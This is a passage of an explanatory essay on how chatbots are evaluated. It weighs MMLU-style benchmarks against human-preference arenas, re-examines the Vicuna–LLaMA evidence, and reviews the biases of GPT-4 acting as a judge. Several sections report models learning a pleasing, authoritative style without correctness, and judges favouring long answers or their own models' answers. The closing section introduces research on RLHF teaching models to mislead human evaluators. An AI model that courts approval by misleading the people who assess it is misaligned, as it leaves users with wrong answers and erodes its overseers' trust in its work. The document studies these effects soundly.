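# Human preference arenas and static benchmarks as measures of chatbot quality

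## Two ways of measuring a chatbot, and what validity means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model trained to converse. People mostly use two methods to find out which chatbot is best. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions given to every model, with the answers usually scored against a key. A preference arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been named Arena since 2026.

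The two kinds of ranking can disagree. In 2023, the founders of Chatbot Arena argued from one such disagreement that benchmarks must fail to measure something users value. They wrote that people strongly prefer a chatbot to the raw model it was trained from, yet the two get nearly the same benchmark scores. Judging that argument requires knowing what that training changes and how each kind of score is produced.

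### Base models and instruction tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. If asked a question, it continues with whatever might plausibly follow, which may or may not include an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

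OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) contains a purer case. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the base model GPT-3 produced more requests of the same sort, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, since the original request could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer.

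Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model follow requests and converse. To make InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI hired labelers to write good answers to customers' prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The labelers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer, and then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This last part is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. InstructGPT's reply to the moon-landing request began "People went to the moon". The labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

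The model learnt rather little from tuning, by OpenAI's account. Tuning used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining, and the company described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It could even lower scores on some academic tests, which OpenAI countered by mixing some of the original training text back in. Lambert similarly says that imitation mostly teaches the format of an answer, while preference training mostly changes style and gives a smaller gain in capability. He distinguishes both from a newer stage in which the model practises on problems with checkable solutions, which does improve its performance on such problems. Findings about the tuning done in 2022 or 2023 therefore may not apply to everything that developers now do to a base model.

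### How MMLU produces a score

The static benchmark in the founders' argument is MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a test of knowledge across 57 subjects. Students collected its 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. In one high-school mathematics question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the test-taker must find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30, and the correct answer is C.

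A base model given only the question may well continue with another exam question instead of an answer. The five-shot format avoids this. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by five example questions, each with its options and the correct letter after the word "Answer:". The test question comes last and ends at "Answer:", so the most natural continuation is a single letter. The tester takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next item of text, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Every model gets the same five examples for a subject, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

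Random guessing would score 25%. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts, each in their own field, would score about 90%.

The five examples show a base model what kind of reply should come next, which is some of what instruction tuning would otherwise do. A model that would ramble in conversation can therefore take this exam without difficulty, and a fault that a user would notice within seconds does not lower its score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because they wanted to measure knowledge that a model had acquired in pretraining.

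### A battle

An arena uses prompts written by its visitors rather than a fixed set of questions. On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, draws new models for the next message. Votes that users cast while they can see the names do not count towards the ranking.

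*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two prompts from real users that show how differently battles can go. One user asked for a snowman version of Hangman, written in Python. GPT-4 wrote the program, while Llama 2 wrote only a seven-step plan. Another user asked which of two films came out first. Both models answered correctly and explained the answer in nearly the same words, so a fair-minded voter would have little reason to choose anything but "tie".

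Voters get no definition of "better". Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because a large crowd of strangers would not apply one grading scale consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like more. But a vote doesn't record the voter's reason, which may be a checked fact, the tone, or the look of the page. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model, then produces the ranking by giving each chatbot a single score based on which others it beat.

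### Two differences and four kinds of test

MMLU and Chatbot Arena differ in two separate ways, their questions and their scoring, and Chiang and colleagues sorted tests by both. Questions can be static (fixed in advance) or live (fresh). Scoring can be based on ground truth, meaning a correct answer or a check that a program runs properly, or on preference, either people's own or a model's approximation of it.

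| | Static questions | Live questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | MMLU | Weekly Codeforces programming contests |
| **Preference** | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten for each of eight kinds of use. In one, the chatbot must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A language model such as GPT-4, called an LLM judge, usually grades the answers from 1 to 10 in place of a person.

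MMLU and Chatbot Arena differ in both the questions they use and how they judge answers. Suppose a model comes fifth on MMLU and first on the arena. Arena visitors may have asked it for wedding speeches, which MMLU does not cover, or they may have asked ordinary exam questions and preferred charming wrong answers to curt right ones. These explanations call for different remedies, but we can't distinguish between them from the rankings alone. To do that, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for instance by having experts check the facts in answers to arena prompts.

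Chiang and colleagues' complaints about static benchmarks also concern separate features. Contamination, in which test questions leak into training data, affects fixed questions however they are scored. A programming contest with new problems every week largely avoids it while still having right answers. The complaint that many real tasks have no single right answer is about ground truth, and new questions would not address it. MMLU's closed, multiple-choice format is a separate issue from its fixed questions, since MT-Bench also has fixed questions but allows open-ended answers.

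The categories in the table are also not cleanly separated. The table counts MT-Bench as a test of preference, but one of its mathematics questions asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, and the only correct answer is 0.

Most published benchmarks are closer to the top row. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a correct answer for at least part of the score, while 13.0% used human ratings.

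### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe intelligence or personality directly and have to infer them from tests. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3 what PEMDAS, the acronym for the order of operations, stands for, it recited all six words correctly, but when given (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3. Asking only what the acronym stands for would therefore have poor construct validity as a test of arithmetic, though it would be fine as a test of recall.

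Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. A clinic might buy the chatbot with the highest mark in MMLU's professional medicine section. The mark has predictive validity for the clinic if staff make better decisions with that chatbot than they would have made with a lower-scoring one. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions about thyroid surgery are some evidence of this, but the decisions themselves would be better evidence. Benchmark makers seldom study such outcomes. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31.2% of the papers compared their test with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

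Both kinds of validity apply to a claim about a score, so the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. An arena vote is about as direct a measurement as there can be of which answer a visitor liked on reading it. Using the vote to measure accuracy, or how much the answer helped an hour later, requires separate evidence, although the phrase "chatbot quality" can easily refer to any of the three.

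Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Zheng and colleagues tested the reliability of an LLM judge by asking GPT-4 which of two very similar answers was better, then swapping their order and asking again. The verdict stayed the same in 65% of cases. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Giving GPT-4 three worked examples of good judging raised the figure to 77.5%, but the researchers left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because a more consistent judge may not be more accurate. They were right to be careful, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be almost perfectly reliable even when the longer answer was worse.

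People also disagree with each other about which answer is better. When two people judged the same pair of MT-Bench answers and neither called a tie, they agreed 81% of the time on the first turn, where chance would give 50%. For battles from Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues found that two experts agreed 79.4% of the time for one pairing of models and 89.8% for another. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than a defect in the measurement.

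A ranking can be much more stable than the individual votes or questions behind it. By early 2024 Chatbot Arena had an average of about 8,000 votes per model, and with that many independent votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. On an MMLU subject with 100 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 5 points, if we treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool. On the full test of 14,079 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points. Small gaps on small tests therefore mean very little, and readers often have no help in spotting them, because only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

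### Which measure is at fault?

Zheng and colleagues argued in 2023 that users strongly prefer tuned chatbots to their base models, while MMLU and similar benchmarks "cannot effectively tell the difference." Their example compared Meta's base model LLaMA with Vicuna, their own tuned version of it. They inferred a "fundamental discrepancy" between what users find useful and what conventional benchmarks reward.

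The pattern Zheng and colleagues describe, if it holds, need not count against the benchmark. If MMLU measures what a model learned in pretraining, and tuning mainly changes what the model does with that knowledge, then a flat score is correct, just as an eye test should show no change after a driving course. The mistake would be to treat MMLU as a measure of how good a chatbot is to use. Zheng and colleagues take a similar view, since they recommend both kinds of test and say that the two measure different aspects of a model.

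The vote could also be the faulty measure. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer, so a rise in preference partly reflects that the training worked, and some of the rise may come from a manner that pleases people without helping them. Manner is unlikely to explain the preference in the moon-landing example, where one model answered and the other did not, but it is a much more plausible explanation when two competent chatbots compete, which is the comparison people mostly use leaderboards for. An argument that starts from base models may therefore be weaker evidence about arena rankings than it seems.

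Neither measure can settle this by itself, because using either as evidence would assume that its own idea of quality is right. Outside evidence could settle it, especially evidence on whether people do better at their own tasks with the chatbot they prefer. But anyone can check one premise of the argument, that MMLU stayed flat, against the published scores.

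## Vicuna and LLaMA: the 2023 comparison behind the claim

Meta published LLaMA, a family of base models, in February 2023, and outside researchers soon began turning it into chatbots. LMSYS, a group of students and professors at Berkeley and four other institutions, built one called Vicuna. *Vicuna* (2023), the group's launch post of 30 March, explains that they trained LLaMA to write ChatGPT's side of about 70,000 conversations that users had shared on the site ShareGPT. The version with 13 billion parameters cost about $300 to train.

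To test Vicuna, the group had GPT-4 write questions, chose 80 of them, and had GPT-4 rate the models' answers. GPT-4 rated Vicuna above both LLaMA and Alpaca, Stanford's tuned LLaMA, on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The post called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". On 3 May, Chiang and colleagues announced Chatbot Arena, which used human votes, with Vicuna-13B at the top of the first leaderboard. In June, Zheng and colleagues combined GPT-4 grading and human votes in one paper, replaced the early questions with MT-Bench, and drew their conclusion about static benchmarks.

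### The claim and its illustration

According to the paper's introduction, neither MMLU nor HELM separates tuned chatbots from their base models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a large set of tests, and reported results for 30 models.

Little evidence supports the claim that HELM fails to detect the effects of tuning. Zheng and colleagues report no HELM scores for LLaMA or Vicuna, and the first finding in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* suggests the opposite. An instruction-tuned OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had the best accuracy across the core tests. A tuned Anthropic model came in the top three, although one untuned rival was ten times its size. These models came from different makers, so the result doesn't show how much tuning improved any one of them, but it is evidence against the claim.

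Zheng and colleagues give an example conversation that begins with an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. The user asked for only the answer. LLaMA-13B replied with a sentence saying that the Federal Reserve buys bonds to increase the money supply, while Vicuna-13B gave option A, that the money supply will increase. Both were right, but only Vicuna followed the instruction. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA's three examples all repeated that the money supply increases; the second added a lower discount rate, and the third mentioned the increase twice. Vicuna wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4, acting as judge, called its answer "relevant and accurate".

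Almost anyone would choose Vicuna's reply, for a reason that an MMLU score would not reflect. But the reply contains an economics mistake, which the judge missed. It says that the purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages, car loans and credit cards. The Federal Reserve describes its purchases of longer-term government securities as a way to push longer-term rates down. Officials expected rates on mortgages and other loans to fall as well, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions* about a bond programme that began in 2011.

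### GPT-4 in place of people

The MT-Bench scores in the paper's main comparison come from GPT-4, not from people. Each is GPT-4's average mark for a model's 160 replies.

To justify using GPT-4 this way, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers from six models. When GPT-4 compared first-turn answers side by side, it agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, excluding ties, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where chance would give 33%. When GPT-4 graded answers one at a time, as it did for the MT-Bench scores, it agreed with people just as often without ties and slightly less often with them (60%).

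GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other (85% versus 81%), partly because of how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three voters. A judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual voters 90% of the time, and that ceiling is a fairer comparison for GPT-4's score than the human agreement rate.

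GPT-4's agreement with human judges also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% for evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. LLaMA against Vicuna is an easy case, so success there is only weak evidence that GPT-4 could rank two good chatbots.

The paper reports several faults in GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, though this bias almost disappeared when one model was much stronger than the other. When the order of the answers was swapped, its verdict stayed the same in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude. To test whether judges preferred longer answers, the researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude each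 preferred it in 91.3%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, but there was too little data to establish favouritism.

Mathematics was a worse problem. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The two chatbots answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the parts as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and judged the second chatbot correct. When the researchers gave it the problem without the chatbots' answers, it got the correct total, 280. In 20 trials of judging math answers, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Showing it a reference answer it had worked out beforehand cut this to three.

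A judge that agrees with people may still fail to recognise a correct answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs in which only one answer is objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o, a later model, picked the correct one 56.57% of the time, not much better than chance. The pairs were hard by design, whereas anyone can see that LLaMA's three examples about the money supply are useless. Still, we should treat an MT-Bench score as an estimate of what people would like, not as a check on facts.

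### Ten models on three tests

Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA on three sets of ShareGPT conversations. "All" is the full collection, which by then held 125,000 conversations after cleaning. "Single" keeps only the first exchange of each conversation. For "Selected," a clustering program picked 3,000 items to cover the range of the collection, each with at least three turns written by GPT-4. The comparison also includes Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 short examples generated with an OpenAI model.

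The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA was pretrained on a trillion tokens. TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its scores are the share of questions the model answers correctly.

| Model | Tuning data (tokens) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 0.26 | 2.61 |
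| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 0.26 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 0.30 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (single) | 184 million | 44.1 | 0.30 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370 million | 52.1 | 0.35 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 70.0 | – | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 86.4 | – | 8.99 |

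The comparison between LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B (all) best supports the paper's argument. They score almost the same on MMLU, at 47.0 and 47.1, but 2.61 and 6.00 on MT-Bench. Someone choosing between them by MMLU alone might well pick LLaMA-13B, which is much worse at conversation.

Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-13B differ in size as well as in tuning, however. Vicuna-7B's base model, LLaMA-7B, scores 35.2 on MMLU. Tuning added 11.9 points to that score, almost the same as the 11.8 points LLaMA-13B gains from being bigger. The tie is therefore good evidence that models with equal MMLU scores can differ greatly in conversation, but it is no evidence that MMLU missed the effect of tuning.

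Every tuned model scored higher on MMLU than its own base. Vicuna-7B gained 8.9 points from the single-exchange data and 2.1 from the selected set, and Vicuna-13B gained 5.1 from the full data. Alpaca's data added 4.9 points to the smaller LLaMA and 1.1 to the larger. Scores barely changed only with the two tiny tuning sets, and with Alpaca's only on the larger model. The 2.1-point gain is still more than three times the standard error of a difference between two scores on the full test.

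So the table partly contradicts the paper's introduction. Zheng and colleagues in effect acknowledge this in their discussion of the results, where they write that tuning on good dialogue can "consistently improve the model performance on MMLU", and that the improvement grows with more data. The score on TruthfulQA, another static benchmark with an answer key, rose from 0.22 to 0.32 with the selected set and no further with the full one. Meta had seen something similar before Vicuna existed. In *LLaMA* (2023), a brief round of instruction tuning raised the 65-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9.

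The table also shows MT-Bench scores staying flat where MMLU scores differ. Vicuna-7B (selected) and Vicuna-7B (all) score nearly the same on MT-Bench, at 5.95 and 6.00, but are almost ten points apart on MMLU. The two untuned LLaMA models are twelve points apart on MMLU, and the weaker one has the slightly higher MT-Bench score. If a flat score were enough to show that MMLU misses something important, these pairs would show the same about MT-Bench, even though a quarter of its questions are about academic knowledge. The untuned models probably score alike on MT-Bench because neither can converse well enough for GPT-4 to judge what it knows.

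Human voters confirmed the gap between Vicuna and LLaMA. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed arena ratings from 42,000 votes alongside the scores on both benchmarks. LLaMA-13B came last with 826, while Vicuna-7B had 1008 and Vicuna-13B had 1061. On the arena's scale, Vicuna-13B's 235-point lead over LLaMA-13B, its base model, means it should win about four in five of their battles that don't end in a tie.

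On the same leaderboard, some chatbots scored much higher than others on MMLU without getting a higher arena rating. Alpaca-13B scored 48.1 on MMLU and had an arena rating of 930. MPT-7B-Chat scored 32.0 and was rated 956, and RWKV-4-Raven-14B scored 25.6, about what guessing would give, and was rated 950. The differences in rating are small and the post gives no margins of error, so voters may not have preferred the other two to Alpaca. But Alpaca's lead of at least 16 points on MMLU clearly didn't put it well ahead in the arena.

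### The inference, step by step

The argument from these observations to a fault in the benchmarks runs roughly as follows:

1. Users strongly prefer a tuned chatbot to its base model.
2. The two models get nearly the same benchmark score.
3. So the benchmark fails to register whatever makes users prefer the tuned model.
4. What users prefer is what makes a chatbot useful.
5. So the benchmark's criteria are out of line with usefulness.

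The arena votes support the premise about users. The premise about flat scores is weak for LLaMA and Vicuna, but it holds elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed a good deal in both directions. The quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. A flat average after tuning therefore does occur and needs an explanation, even if Vicuna is a poor example of it.

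Equating preference with usefulness is an assumption, and the Federal Reserve dialogue illustrates the risk. A user who liked Vicuna's answer and took out a mortgage because of it would have been worse off. The conclusion also may not apply to leaderboard comparisons, because a benchmark could miss the whole difference between a chatbot and its base model and still capture most of the difference between two chatbots.

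### Four explanations of a flat score

If users prefer the tuned model and the benchmark score really is flat, there are at least four possible explanations, and they can all be true at once.

**The benchmark omits an ability that users value.** This is the paper's own explanation. MMLU, for example, has no follow-up questions about a model's last answer, and chatbots differ a lot in how well they handle these. In LMSYS's breakdown of MT-Bench, WizardLM-30B and WizardLM-13B scored 7.13 and 7.12 on the first turn, but 6.89 and 5.59 on the second. A test confined to single questions would miss that difference, whoever did the scoring. But votes aren't the only way to fill such a gap. One MT-Bench follow-up calls for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A, and a short program could check the result.

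**MMLU's five solved examples partly substitute for tuning.** In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about six points lower without them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* doesn't compare the base and tuned models on free-response questions, because OpenAI's way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. If this explanation is right, the gap between base and tuned models should widen when testers remove the examples. The 2023 table can't settle this because it has no MMLU scores without examples. The researchers did run TruthfulQA without examples, and its scores responded at once to tuning, but it also tests something different.

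Base models can also do badly at multiple-choice exams even when they are given five examples. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* reports that OPT-175B, a base model from Meta, scored 79.1% on a test of common sense when it rated each option separately. When it saw all the options together in a five-shot exam format, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. A low score in this format can therefore mean that a model is bad at the format, and some of Vicuna's gain on MMLU may be skill at picking letters rather than new knowledge. The full tuning set is less than a two-thousandth of the size of LLaMA's pretraining data, so that would not be surprising.

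If tuning changed only the presentation, a flat score on a knowledge test is correct. Zheng and colleagues lean towards this view of their smallest tuning set, which they say can "quickly teach the model a style preferred by GPT-4". Alpaca-7B was tuned on almost the same amount of data, but the answers in its data average 65 tokens, compared with 343 in Zheng's set. Alpaca-7B did better than the model tuned on Zheng's set on MMLU (40.1 to 37.3) and much worse on MT-Bench (4.54 to 5.95), as we would expect if the MT-Bench judge were rewarding fuller answers. But the two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of turns and the model that wrote the answers.

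Presentation can't fully explain the difference between LLaMA and Vicuna, because LLaMA's reply about daily life contained no examples from daily life and would have left a user without an answer. Presentation may better explain the gap between Vicuna and stronger chatbots. In the pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B won 39.7% of its writing contests and GPT-3.5 won 50.9%, but in mathematics they won 18.0% and 63.8%. Imitating ChatGPT's conversations brought Vicuna fairly close on tasks where style matters a lot, but left it far behind on tasks that require a correct answer.

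Vicuna's tuning suited the preference measure. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, its selected version learned from GPT-4's, and GPT-4 was the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of arrangement, in which a judge is related to the model that wrote a chatbot's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, tuned copies of the same base model on each set of answers, and used the three teachers to judge the resulting students. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured their own student. With Mistral-7B as the base model, each judge's win rate for its own student was on average 23.6% higher, in relative terms, than the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. There was almost no such effect between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias between the GPT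 and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, so part of the bias came from style.

Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with human votes on pairs in which one answer came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other model's. The effect on rankings was modest. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by GPT-4, than on the human-voted arena.

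A bias of that size is too small to explain the jump from 2.61 to 6.00, and arena voters, whom neither model was trained to imitate, also put Vicuna far above LLaMA. But the human votes don't completely rule out fitting, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to produce answers that human raters liked, and Vicuna may have picked up some of the same habits by copying those answers.

### Omitting something and measuring the wrong thing

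These explanations imply different things about what, if anything, is wrong with MMLU. A benchmark that measures one quality properly but leaves out another needs a second test alongside it, while one whose score doesn't track the quality it is supposed to measure needs replacing.

The 2023 results are evidence that MMLU leaves out part of chatbot quality. They don't show that it fails as a test of knowledge, because they include no model that scored well on MMLU without having the knowledge. If tuning changed only presentation, even the claim that MMLU leaves something out is doubtful, because it depends on whether presentation should count as part of quality.

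Zheng and colleagues advise using both kinds of benchmark and remark that "no single benchmark can determine model quality". Both statements fit this milder reading better than their phrase "fundamental discrepancy" does. Arena's founders had already warned on its blog in May 2023 that votes on ordinary conversations were of limited use for showing differences in rarer abilities such as complex reasoning, which research benchmarks do test.

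## Later tuning experiments that read the gap differently

The Vicuna results can't distinguish between the four explanations of a flat score: an omitted ability, help from solved examples, a change only in presentation, and fitting to whoever does the rating. Several other groups, one of them a year before Vicuna, ran experiments that can partly distinguish between them, because they tuned a model and then measured both how much people or judges liked its answers and how many were correct.

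### InstructGPT: preferred answers, lower scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers added a few well-chosen examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. Without any training, the examples removed about two fifths of InstructGPT's lead over an even split. This supports the idea that solved examples can partly replace tuning, though most of the lead remained.

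Tuning lowered GPT-3's scores on tests including SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text; and French-to-English translation. OpenAI then mixed pretraining text into the tuning, which raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered part of the loss on the others. Labelers liked the model about equally with and without this fix. The difference showed up in the benchmark scores but not in the preference ratings, which is the reverse of the 2023 complaint.

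Ouyang and colleagues thought that public benchmarks omit most of what customers want. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the customers' prompts, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. To test this, they tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark tasks phrased as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. All three models had learned to follow instructions, so the choice of training material must account for much of the difference.

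The result could also be explained by InstructGPT having simply learned its raters' tastes. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate as those who had, so it had not just learned the tastes of particular people, but it could still have learned tastes that most people share. Labelers also saw an improvement in substance. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text supplied, they found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

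### Copied style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT, much of it from ShareGPT, the site that supplied Vicuna's data. About 70 crowdworkers compared the tuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal or better. Yet scores on MMLU, on a programming test and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, stayed flat or fell. On Natural Questions the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

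The researchers concluded that the model had copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily tuned version did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's outputs and 98% of the tuned model's. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was entirely wrong.

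This is good evidence for the presentation explanation, but of a slightly different gap. The crowdworkers compared the tuned model with ChatGPT, not with LLaMA, so style explains why a weak chatbot looked nearly as good as a strong one. Style doesn't fully explain the improvement over the base models, because Gudibande and colleagues report that those often failed to follow instructions while the tuned ones stayed on task. The benchmark scores also didn't have to stay flat. Tuning on 6,000 synthetic questions resembling Natural Questions raised the same model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27, and Vicuna-13B had gained on MMLU from similar conversations.

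In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned the same base model, LLaMA-13B, separately on each of twelve datasets. They tested each tuned model on MMLU without solved examples in the prompt, and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Half of the datasets appear below.

| Tuning data | Average answer length in the data (tokens) | MMLU (%) | Win rate against Davinci-003 (%) |
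|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | – |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| SuperNI | 39 | 49.7 | 4.2 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5 |

Flan V2 and SuperNI consist of older research datasets rewritten as instructions, with very short answers. The model tuned on Flan V2 nearly ties with the one tuned on ShareGPT on MMLU, but GPT-4 prefers the ShareGPT model to Davinci-003 twenty times as often. This comparison is much cleaner than Zheng and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B, because the two models share a base and a size. It confirms that a model's MMLU score doesn't show how well it converses. Tuning did affect MMLU, though, raising both models' scores by at least seven points. Across all twelve datasets, the correlation between MMLU scores and GPT-4's preferences is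 only about 0.2.

The win rate did correlate closely (0.96) with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, and some of the relationship is surely legitimate, since a 31-token reply is useless to someone who asks for a cover letter. But a judge that favored long, varied answers would produce the same correlation. A check by 18 human annotators, who marked an answer as acceptable if it met the request without significant errors or repetition, suggests that GPT-4's preferences did not fully reflect acceptability. GPT-4 gave a small model tuned on the full mixture of data a higher win rate (48.6%) than a model nine times its size tuned only on human-written data (43.4%), yet the annotators found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

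The study also helps show how MMLU's solved examples affect the gain from tuning. Untuned LLaMA-13B scored 42.3 without the examples, compared with 47.0 with them in the 2023 comparison. Tuning on ShareGPT added 7.0 points without examples, while Vicuna-13B's tuning had added 5.1 points with them. A larger gain without examples is what we would expect if examples and tuning provide some of the same benefit, but the difference is only about two points, and the two groups didn't train their models identically.

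### Approval and correctness on the same questions

In all of these studies, most of the approval came from one set of prompts and most of the correctness scores from another, so a gap between them may be due to the questions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) scored the same answers twice, once by human judgment and once against a known solution, so neither a missing topic nor an exam format can explain a gap. They also asked people whether an answer was correct, rather than which answer they liked, and paid them more for a correct verdict.

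One task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide, with access to the passage. The other task used APPS, which has programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it. The models had already learned each task by imitation, so the experiment isolates the effect of the RLHF stage. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

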